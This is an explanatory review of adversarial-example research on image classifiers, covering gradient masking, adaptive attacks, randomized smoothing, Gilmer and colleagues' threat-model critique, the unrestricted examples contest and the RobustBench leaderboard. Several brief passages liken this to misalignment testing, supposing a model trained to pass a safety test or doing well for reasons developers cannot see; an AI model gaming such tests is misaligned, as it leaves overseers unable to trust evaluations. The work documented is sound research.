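Some defences mask gradients with randomness. Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount and surrounded it with a random border of zeros. An attacker who computes a gradient for one choice of size and border may find that the change fails for another. The solution is to average over many random draws, t₁ to tₙ, at each step:

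gradient ≈ (1/n) × [ gradient of loss(θ, t₁(x), y) + … + gradient of loss(θ, tₙ(x), y) ]

The defence's developers had considered an attack on a small set of fixed random choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when it had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as successful.

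Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times. PixelDefend used a generative model, which estimates how likely an image is, to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy and thought differentiating through the whole process was impractical. An attack that skipped this calculation, treating the process as the identity function when computing gradients, reduced the accuracy to 9%.

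Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. By the researchers' own classification, their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held, though one held mainly because it claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit.

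### Warning signs

Developers may not notice that a defence masks gradients, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists symptoms to look for. In each, a stronger attacker appears to do no better than a weaker one, or to do worse. For example, an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, random guessing should not find adversarial images where gradient search finds none, and a much larger ε should make attacks succeed much more often. An attacker who can see the parameters should also beat one who can't. Thermometer encoding failed this last test. Adversarial images made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack its developers used.

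Very large perturbation limits provide a simple check on claims of robustness. If every pixel may change by more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so it can get only about 10% right on ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues had earlier reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attacker. Shaham's team had tested only with the fast gradient sign method.

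These checks can reveal a bad evaluation, but passing them all doesn't show that a defence is robust.

### Defences with adaptive tests also fell

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences had such tests in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses before designing an attack.

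They circumvented all thirteen defences, reducing accuracy well below what the developers had claimed, though not always to zero. They contacted the developers of every defence, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. The attacks used only known techniques, so the developers could in principle have found the problems themselves.

Some defences still failed because of gradient masking. The defence *k*-winners-take-all keeps only the *k* largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. The defence's developers intended this effect and, with adversarial training added, reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000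 slightly different copies of the image at each step of their attack, which reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

Another defence's code took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, this leaves the score unchanged, but it makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

Other evaluations failed because the attack optimised the wrong quantity. One defence used a separate detector for each class, gave the image the label whose detector had the highest score, and rejected the image if that score was too low. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that its developers had done everything right. But the developers' attack aimed only to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises both by 4, the wrong class's score rises from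 3 to 7, but the correct class still wins with 9. A better attack chooses one wrong class at a time and increases its lead over the other classes. With this change, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

Developers testing their own defences often copied an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence, or combined so many goals in one loss function that gradient descent couldn't achieve them all together. They also have less reason than an outsider to keep trying after an attack fails, because they want the defence to hold.

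### The evaluation rule that resulted

These studies established the rule that a defence deserves little trust until people who know how it works have seriously tried to break it. Developers also shouldn't restrict the attacker in ways the threat model doesn't justify. For example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject small limits on computing time, because a classifier still makes the same mistakes if a defence slows an attack from one second to ten.

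The rule also means that researchers should count an image as safe only if it survives every attack they tried. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another attack fools it on a different 40. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker can try both, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in evaluations, warning that following it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows why the warning was needed. An appendix goes through the checklist point by point, but its threat model entry mostly lists things the defence doesn't use, such as a detector, instead of what an attacker knows and can do. The appendix also lists a general-purpose attack as adaptive, alongside one designed for the model.

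Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks is enough to test a defence, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They concluded in 2020 that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand, and reported that AutoAttack, a leading automated suite, had only partly broken two defences that they broke completely.

The rule seems to have improved the literature. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention, and describes adversarial training as one of the few methods that still show an advantage under adaptive testing. This judgement is informal, but it fits the record up to 2020.

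The rule doesn't depend on images or norm balls, so it could also apply to a test for misalignment. A developer could ask people who know how a safety measure works to look for harmful behaviour that it misses, provided they could recognise that behaviour.

### A proof from random noise

Failed attacks can't prove that a classifier is robust, so some researchers worked on certified defences. Exact methods could determine whether any change within a given size limit would fool a network, but only for networks of moderate size. Faster methods gave more conservative answers and didn't scale to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a stronger guarantee for randomized smoothing, an existing method that did scale to ImageNet.

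Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from its votes. Given an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p_A is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, the new classifier gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance R, where:

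R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because, if an attacker shifts an image slightly, most of its noisy copies could also have come from the original image, so the base classifier's votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which the base classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could then reduce the winning label's share from 90% to about 61%, which still wins. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

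The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound on p_A. If 90,000 copies received the winning label, the certified radius in the example would be about 0.63 instead of 0.64. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and that classifier labelled 44% of unaltered images correctly. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate.

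### What the proof does not cover

A certified radius of 0.64 is small. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, each value can change by about 3 steps out of 255. The usual maximum-norm limit allows 8, so the certificate doesn't cover all changes within that limit. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about a third of a step.

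Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee cannot extend beyond R without more information about the base classifier, because for any larger change, there is some base classifier with the same probabilities for which that change would alter the answer. The guarantee therefore does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a sign when the resulting change is larger than R.

An attacker who stays inside the radius can't make the smoothed classifier return a wrong label, but might stop it from returning one at all. The classifier declines to answer when the vote among noisy copies of the input is too close, and a change slightly shorter than R can produce a near tie.

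A certificate guarantees only that the classifier would give the same label to images near the one it received. That label can still be wrong, and an attacker may already have altered the image. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, who altered images by more than the certified limit, though the changes were still hard to see. The classifier gave the altered images wrong labels along with "spoofed" certificates. These certificates were mathematically valid, since nearby images did receive the same wrong label, but they would have misled a user who took them as evidence that nobody had tampered with the image.

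## The 2018 objection that the standard attack matches no real threat

Even a perfect certificate gives no protection against an attacker who makes more than small changes. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues said they could find no real attacker who was limited to small changes. They criticized research that presented norm-ball defences as security, but did not object to studying norm balls for other reasons or to older work on spam and malware, which had started from real attackers.

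"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) argued that researchers tested nearly all defences against adversarial examples under the same rules about what an attacker could do. It argued that no real attacker seemed to be bound by those rules, and that attackers usually had easier options. It concluded that doing better under the rules had no clear relationship to security.

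### The standard rules

Many defence papers never stated what the attacker could do, so Gilmer and his co-authors inferred it from how each paper tested its defence. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the same source as the training data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the classifier mislabels the changed image.

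The standard attack requires the attacker to start from a given image, which is as restrictive as the limit on how much the attacker can change it. A spammer writes a message from scratch with the filter in mind rather than altering a random email.

These rules come closest to describing an attacker whose changes must be impossible to notice, but they describe even that attacker badly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes most of the pixel values, so the distance is large in any norm. An ε large enough to include the shift would also allow changes that anyone would notice.

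### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and his co-authors then listed five constraints that an attacker might face and looked for a realistic example of each:

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Must start from a given input and make a change that people can't detect | None found |
| Must start from a given input and preserve its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
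| May supply anything that looks genuine to people | People banned from an area try to get one of their group past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| May supply anything that carries certain content | A spammer has to deliver an advertisement |
| May supply anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates make changes of this kind, and some film a television screen. The banned group can choose which member to disguise, and that member only has to pass as an ordinary person. Malware authors belong in the fourth row with the spammer, because they can rewrite or encrypt their program as long as it still works.

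The argument centres on the empty first row. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But none of the attackers in the cases the researchers considered *needed* to be undetectable. If a defence blocks every undetectable change, the attacker can make a more obvious one or start from a different input.

This premise rests on a failed search for a realistic case, and one could still turn up. Gilmer and his co-authors acknowledged this and described their own examples as sketches by people who didn't fully understand the systems involved. Still, the defence papers claimed to improve security, so it was reasonable to expect them to describe at least one attacker their defences would stop.

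### The stop sign and the test set attack

The example that defence papers used most often was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and his co-authors point out that an attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise to design and may not work on the car's actual software. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to be safe at a junction where the sign is missing.

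The comparison is incomplete because human drivers and road crews will notice a fallen sign, while a pattern that misleads only machines might stay up for weeks. An attacker therefore has a reason to avoid attention, but not to stay inside a norm ball, and the best-known altered stop signs had stickers that anyone could see.

One paper proposed a licence plate with a subtle pattern that traffic cameras would misread. But people can review the photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's fine can contest it. An attacker would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph, so human reviewers can't read it either.

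Gilmer and his co-authors also proposed the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it made some errors on ordinary test images, and many made more errors than an undefended model.

In the previous section, the ordinary photograph network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images and the adversarially trained one misclassified 12.7%. An attacker who submits random photographs would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to fool the ordinary network and about 8 to fool the adversarially trained one. Goodfellow used the same name for a slightly different attack, in which the attacker searches for one mistake and then sends that input repeatedly.

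People with no special knowledge do attack classifiers in this way. Gilmer and his co-authors searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They found pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

They also had a theoretical reason to care about ordinary errors. In earlier work on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, Gilmer and others had shown that an attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The networks were already about as robust in the Euclidean norm as their error rates allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that robustness and error rate are so tightly linked for real photographs.

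### Background pixels and random lines

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence designed for the standard rules protected against a less restricted attacker. They used the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which many researchers had tried and failed to break under the maximum-norm rules. The new attacker could change an image in any way that left the original digit recognisable to people.

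One attack changed only the background around the digit. A pixel counted as background if it was more than two steps, horizontally and vertically combined, from every pixel brighter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker could set background pixels to any value, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

The other, cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and, if the classifier still gave the right answer, tried another. The attacker needed no access to the parameters, architecture or training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was 6.

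Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only within ε = 0.3, so these results don't contradict them. But the results show that better defences of the same kind would be unlikely to help. The background changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits. A developer couldn't solve this by raising ε and retraining, because the labels copied from the original images would no longer be reliable.

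The experiment is limited as evidence about security. Handwritten digits have a plain black background, so an attacker can easily change much of the image without affecting the content. The rule for finding the background was also specific to this dataset, and with photographs an attacker might have to mark the background by hand.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of it, and the paper includes a section giving his view. His co-authors thought that a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that this volume usually doesn't matter. He argued that ordinary use depends on how often errors occur, while security also depends on whether an attacker can find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models.

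His example was the fast gradient sign method. It produces one altered image for each original, and the set of these altered images has zero volume in the space of possible inputs. A classifier could therefore misclassify all of them without increasing its error volume. But anyone with access to the gradient can compute them, and they fool most undefended networks.

Goodfellow therefore didn't accept that a defence makes a system less secure whenever it increases ordinary errors. He thought that developers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose the model that makes the fewest errors overall. If all errors are equally costly, a defence is worth using when the share of attacked inputs exceeds:

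accuracy lost on clean inputs / (accuracy lost on clean inputs + accuracy gained on attacked inputs)

Adversarial training lowered the photograph networks' accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate, a gain of 45.8 points if the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. On that assumption, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only when more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of images are attacked. Goodfellow gave a threshold of 7.1% for a different defence on ImageNet. In the same comparison, a network trained against projected gradient descent was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

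These thresholds could be too low, because a better attack would reduce the accuracy gained. The calculation also assumes that the number of attacks doesn't depend on the model, although attackers may prefer systems that are easy to fool.

The dissent weakens the argument from the test set attack, but it doesn't show that norm-ball defences provide security. In his lecture a month earlier, Goodfellow had described the norm ball as a tool for basic research, not a model of real security problems.

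### A necessary condition

A defender of the norm ball could reply that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, even if it isn't sufficient. An attacker who may make any change that preserves an image's content may also make a tiny one. Gilmer and his co-authors accept this, since an undetectable change preserves the content by definition. So if ε is small enough to keep labels correct, robust accuracy against all content-preserving changes can't exceed robust accuracy inside the ball.

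This makes the norm ball much better for showing that a classifier is insecure than for showing that it is secure. The photograph network's 45.8% accuracy is bad news because accuracy can only stay the same or fall against a less restricted attacker. The digit network's 89.3% turned out to be very little evidence of security, since changes to the background reduced accuracy to 0%.

The reply also applies only when security depends on the classifier alone. A social media site that lets users report banned images may be able to tolerate a weak classifier. Low error on ordinary inputs is just as necessary as robustness to small changes when an attacker can submit many ordinary inputs. It is therefore hard to justify reducing ordinary accuracy to improve that robustness without knowing which attack is more likely.

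### Goodfellow's verdict on the toy problem

Researchers had originally chosen the norm ball because it let them copy labels from the original inputs. Goodfellow called it a toy game and compared it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He had hoped that something simple, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, would solve the problem both for points that researchers could label easily and for points they couldn't.

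As of June 2018, the best results came from training directly on the quantity researchers used to measure success, and the resulting defences didn't generalise outside the norm ball. For example, other researchers broke the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues with an attack that limited the sum of the pixel changes instead of the largest change. Certified defences had the same limitation.

Performance inside the ball was a useful sign of more general robustness only while developers didn't train for it directly. Once they did, a model could score high just by learning to handle that kind of change. Developers would face the same problem if they trained a model to pass the test they used to look for misalignment.

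Goodfellow suggested looking for indirect methods, which improve robustness without training on attacked inputs. One candidate was label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain about the correct label. He thought such methods were more likely to work against new attacks because they hadn't been fitted to an existing one. He offered this as a research proposal and didn't show that any of the methods generalised.

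### Features and bugs

Gilmer and his co-authors suggested that researchers could present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. The best-known example is "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019), which argued that images contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the correct label. On this view, a network that changes its answer when a small perturbation alters these patterns is responding to useful information rather than malfunctioning.

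In one experiment, researchers slightly altered images so that a standard network gave them a wrong label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that people saw as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images, and it classified ordinary photographs much more accurately than chance. The small alterations must therefore have contained information that helps a network recognise real cats.

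Critics in the published discussion thought this was a special case of a known problem, that models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. They described an experiment that filtered out everything except the finest detail from ImageNet pictures. The results looked plain grey to people, but models trained on them still labelled 50% correctly. They also pointed out that adversarial training can make a model worse at handling other changes. In one test, it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They wanted researchers to study many kinds of fragility instead of concentrating on small perturbations.

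Ilyas and colleagues agreed that models should withstand a much broader set of changes. But they wanted to show that models use patterns people can't perceive, and finding more such patterns would support their case. The security objection doesn't affect this use of norm balls, because the experiment doesn't depend on a realistic attacker. The finding also has some relevance to misalignment, because a model can do well on ordinary tests for reasons its developers wouldn't recognise by looking at the data, although that alone doesn't mean it has unintended aims.

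### A contest without a norm ball

Two months after the objection appeared, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that removed the limit on perturbations. Goodfellow was again a co-author, along with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) invited other researchers to take part.

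The classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, but could decline to answer. Attackers had full access to it and could submit any picture, including one made from scratch. They broke a defence if they submitted even one picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed one of the two objects and that the classifier confidently labelled as the other.

The organisers planned to give half the prize money to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. People would check every submitted picture, so nobody had to copy its label from a nearby image. The judges accepted only pictures of a complete, unobstructed object that filled at least half the frame, so that a dispute over an ambiguous picture wouldn't decide the result.

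Brown and colleagues estimated what fraction of all possible images the standard rules covered. They considered images of 229 by 229 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, and counted those within 16 steps of any of 40,152 ImageNet test images. They reported a fraction of about one in 10^4,494, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, since their formula gives roughly one in 10^47,000. Either number exaggerates the practical gap, because almost all possible images look like static.

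The contest aimed for a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, which would protect against accidents as well as attacks. This goal was closer to the concerns of AI safety than robustness within a norm ball was. But the rules required a classifier to answer on only 80% of a private set of clean pictures and let it decline to answer on anything else. A classifier could therefore win by rejecting almost every unusual picture, which would make it safe but not very useful.

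Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One used small shifts and rotations, and the other two used norm-bounded perturbations. They expected some uninteresting defences to succeed, and they built one that added random noise to the picture and reported only its top answer, without a probability. The noise defeated the norm-bounded attack that moves along the classifier's decision boundary, because the boundary shifted slightly between runs. Hiding the probabilities defeated the other norm-bounded attack through gradient masking.

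The contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives these results for accuracy on the 80% of pictures where each classifier was most confident:

| Classifier | Shifts and rotations | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's undefended baseline, September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

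The organisers said in April 2020 that they were verifying the last result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The launch seems never to have happened. Users later asked on the project's discussion page whether the organisers had abandoned the contest. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025.

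The contest showed that researchers could defeat three attacks they knew in advance, which its organisers had never considered the hard part. It did not show whether any classifier could withstand 90 days of unrestricted attacks, even on a task this simple.

A separate competition later took up the same idea. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), by a group that included researchers from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, argued that real attackers can make large, visible changes as long as people still recognise the picture.

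### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Gilmer and his co-authors had also suggested an easier fix. Researchers could choose several kinds of change that preserve an image's content, keep some of them out of training, and test the model on those. This would give some indication of how a defence might handle an attack its developers hadn't thought of.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test of this kind called ImageNet-UA. Two of the five researchers worked at OpenAI. The team created four new attacks and used the test to evaluate existing defences, which provided little robustness to attacks not used in their training. A good score against maximum-norm attacks gave only a narrow picture of how robust a model was.

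The work was motivated by AI safety as well as security. Open Philanthropy gave $2,351 towards its computing and other technology costs as part of a programme on risks from advanced AI.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defined the problem. Let L_N(f) be the average loss of a model f when the attacker makes the worst change in an allowed set N. Adversarial training tries to reduce this loss.

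The developer trains against a set of changes, S, but the attacker can use a larger set, T, that contains S. For example, S might contain changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, while T also contains small rotations. Since the attacker can still choose anything in S, L_T(f) can't be lower than L_S(f), but a test limited to S can't measure the difference.

Testing on unexpected attacks is closer to the problem of misalignment than testing inside a known norm ball. A developer who suspects that a model will sometimes behave badly may not know what kind of input would cause it. But once researchers publish the attacks, developers can train on them, and a high score may again show only that the model has learned to handle those attacks.

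Neither repair replaced the norm ball. RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard in 2020, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) still used a ball of radius ε to illustrate how attackers create adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues had observed that rules with a measurable outcome make it easy to write follow-up papers. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, an online forum post about their argument, suggested that researchers may have liked these attacks because one short equation defines them and studying them requires no knowledge of a specific application.

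## The RobustBench leaderboard

By 2020, researchers had proposed so many defences against adversarial examples that readers often couldn't tell which ones worked. Researchers chose which attacks to test their own defences against, and some of these attacks were weak. In October 2020, researchers at Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every defence with the same attacks on the same images.

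Croce and colleagues point out that earlier competitions to compare defences, held in 2017 and 2018, had closing dates, so they could rank only the defences that existed at the time. An earlier site, RobustML, collected developers' claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but they didn't do so often enough.

### How an entry gets its score

The most crowded ranking uses CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To enter, developers need a public paper on their method and normally have to share the trained network. The organisers then test it themselves with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It consists of four attacks:

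1. Projected gradient descent on the usual training loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically.
2. Projected gradient descent on a loss that measures the correct label's lead relative to the spread of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no labels but can make the gradient of the usual loss vanish. It has no effect on this loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
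4. Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works even when the gradient is useless.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so developers can't weaken it by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein found that some classifiers almost completely defeated one or more of its four attacks, but at least one always worked well.

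Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to fool, and an image counts as correct only if it survives all four. Suppose a network labels 930 out of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly:

| Attack | Images attacked | Images fooled | Images still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 930 | 180 | 750 |
| 2 | 750 | 14 | 736 |
| 3 | 736 | 1 | 735 |
| 4 | 735 | 0 | 735 |

The network's robust accuracy is 73.5%. AutoAttack would have printed a warning if Square Attack, a black-box attack, had fooled the network on more than two images (0.2% of the total) that the white-box attacks had missed, because that is a sign of gradient masking.

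RobustBench excludes networks whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, networks whose answers depend on random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. These features often mask gradients, so researchers have to design an attack for each defence by hand. The rule against randomness also excludes randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, and said they would relax them once reliable automatic tests existed.

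Anyone can submit a better attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score as the "best known" robust accuracy. For example, one network that used *k*-winners-take-all had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but Square Attack caused more than ten points of the drop, which was suspicious. So Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again from 30 starting points and got 7.40%.

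AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a 2021 defence more seriously. The defence added a component based on differential equations to an existing network and scored 71.28%. That score would still have been enough for first place on a 2024 copy of the leaderboard, which is preserved on Carlini's website in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models. But adversarial images made for the original network reduced the defence's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's own score of 66.56%. The new component had apparently made the network less robust and harder to test.

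### The record since 2020

In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best score of 65.87%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. Four other defences scored below 2%, although leading conferences had accepted two of them. The record then rose as follows:

| Date | Robust accuracy | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | A very large network and extra photographs |
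| March 2021 | 66.56% | A new way of varying the training images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million images from a better image generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network architecture |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | A larger network, more generated images and more computing |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | A modification to the previous record holder after training |

Most of the gains came from data. In October 2020, the leading architecture scored 57.14% when its developers trained it only on CIFAR-10's own training images, almost nine points less than with extra photographs. More than three years later, in the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, the best score among entries that used neither extra photographs nor generated images was still only 58.09%.

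Scores depended on the quality of the generated images as well as their number. A 2021 network trained with 100 million generated images scored 63.38%, while a 2023 network with the same architecture scored 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator. Larger networks also scored higher. With the same 100 million images, a small network scored 58.50% and a very large one scored 66.10%.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the latest record in *MeanSparse* by adding a step to the network that held the previous record, without changing its parameters. The step comes before each activation function, the part of a layer that makes the network nonlinear. If a value is close to its average over the training images, the step replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. They tried several thresholds for closeness and kept the one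 that gave the best robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Adding MeanSparse raised the score by 1.57 points, but there is reason to be cautious about the gain. MeanSparse has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, and steps like this made earlier defences seem robust. Square Attack offers some protection against overestimating robustness in this way because it doesn't use gradients, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would be a better test.

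In July 2026, MeanSparse was still first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 networks in this ranking, none published after 2024. The project's code also seems to have become less active. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed its last update as 31 March.

### How far more computing could go

The 73.71% record came from a study of whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked images. If the generated images are as good as real ones, it is:

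loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other quantities from their results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains no matter how much compute a developer uses.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, compared with the earlier network's 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computing to train their record network.

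The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. The researchers estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is on the order of a billion times the computing used for the record network. They concluded that further progress needed better algorithms and architectures.

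This prediction extends the formula far beyond the networks used to fit it, so the 10^30 figure is very uncertain. It also assumes that developers keep using much the same training method. But it suggests that scaling up that method alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues compared their best network with people. AutoAttack had left 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly labelled. Three members of the research team looked at the other 2,629 attacked images, and on average labelled about 1,675 of them correctly. If people would also get all of the first 7,371 right, their accuracy would be:

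(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the original versions. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted the picture. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly seemed to show an object of a different class. Without the invalid images, the network's score would be 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.5%.

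Croce and colleagues set the benchmark's perturbation limit at 8/255 on the understanding that changes of this size wouldn't alter an image's correct label. That seems to be wrong for about 7% of the test images when AutoAttack targets a robust network. Some apparent failures are therefore reasonable answers, and a network would have to give labels that people would reject to get a perfect score.

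The human study was small, and its participants were members of the research team. They also made mistakes on some of the unaltered photographs, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The 90.5% doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network and nobody can run a gradient attack on a person. Its agreement with the formula's 90% may be partly a coincidence.

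### Carlini's case for a plateau

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, had helped break many of the defences described earlier. He drew a pessimistic lesson from the leaderboard and presented it to AI alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, as a warning about what might happen to their field.

The speaker showed the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack over time. Progress had looked roughly linear up to 2020, but he said it had since levelled off. Someone extending the earlier trend might have expected about 90% accuracy by the time of the talk.

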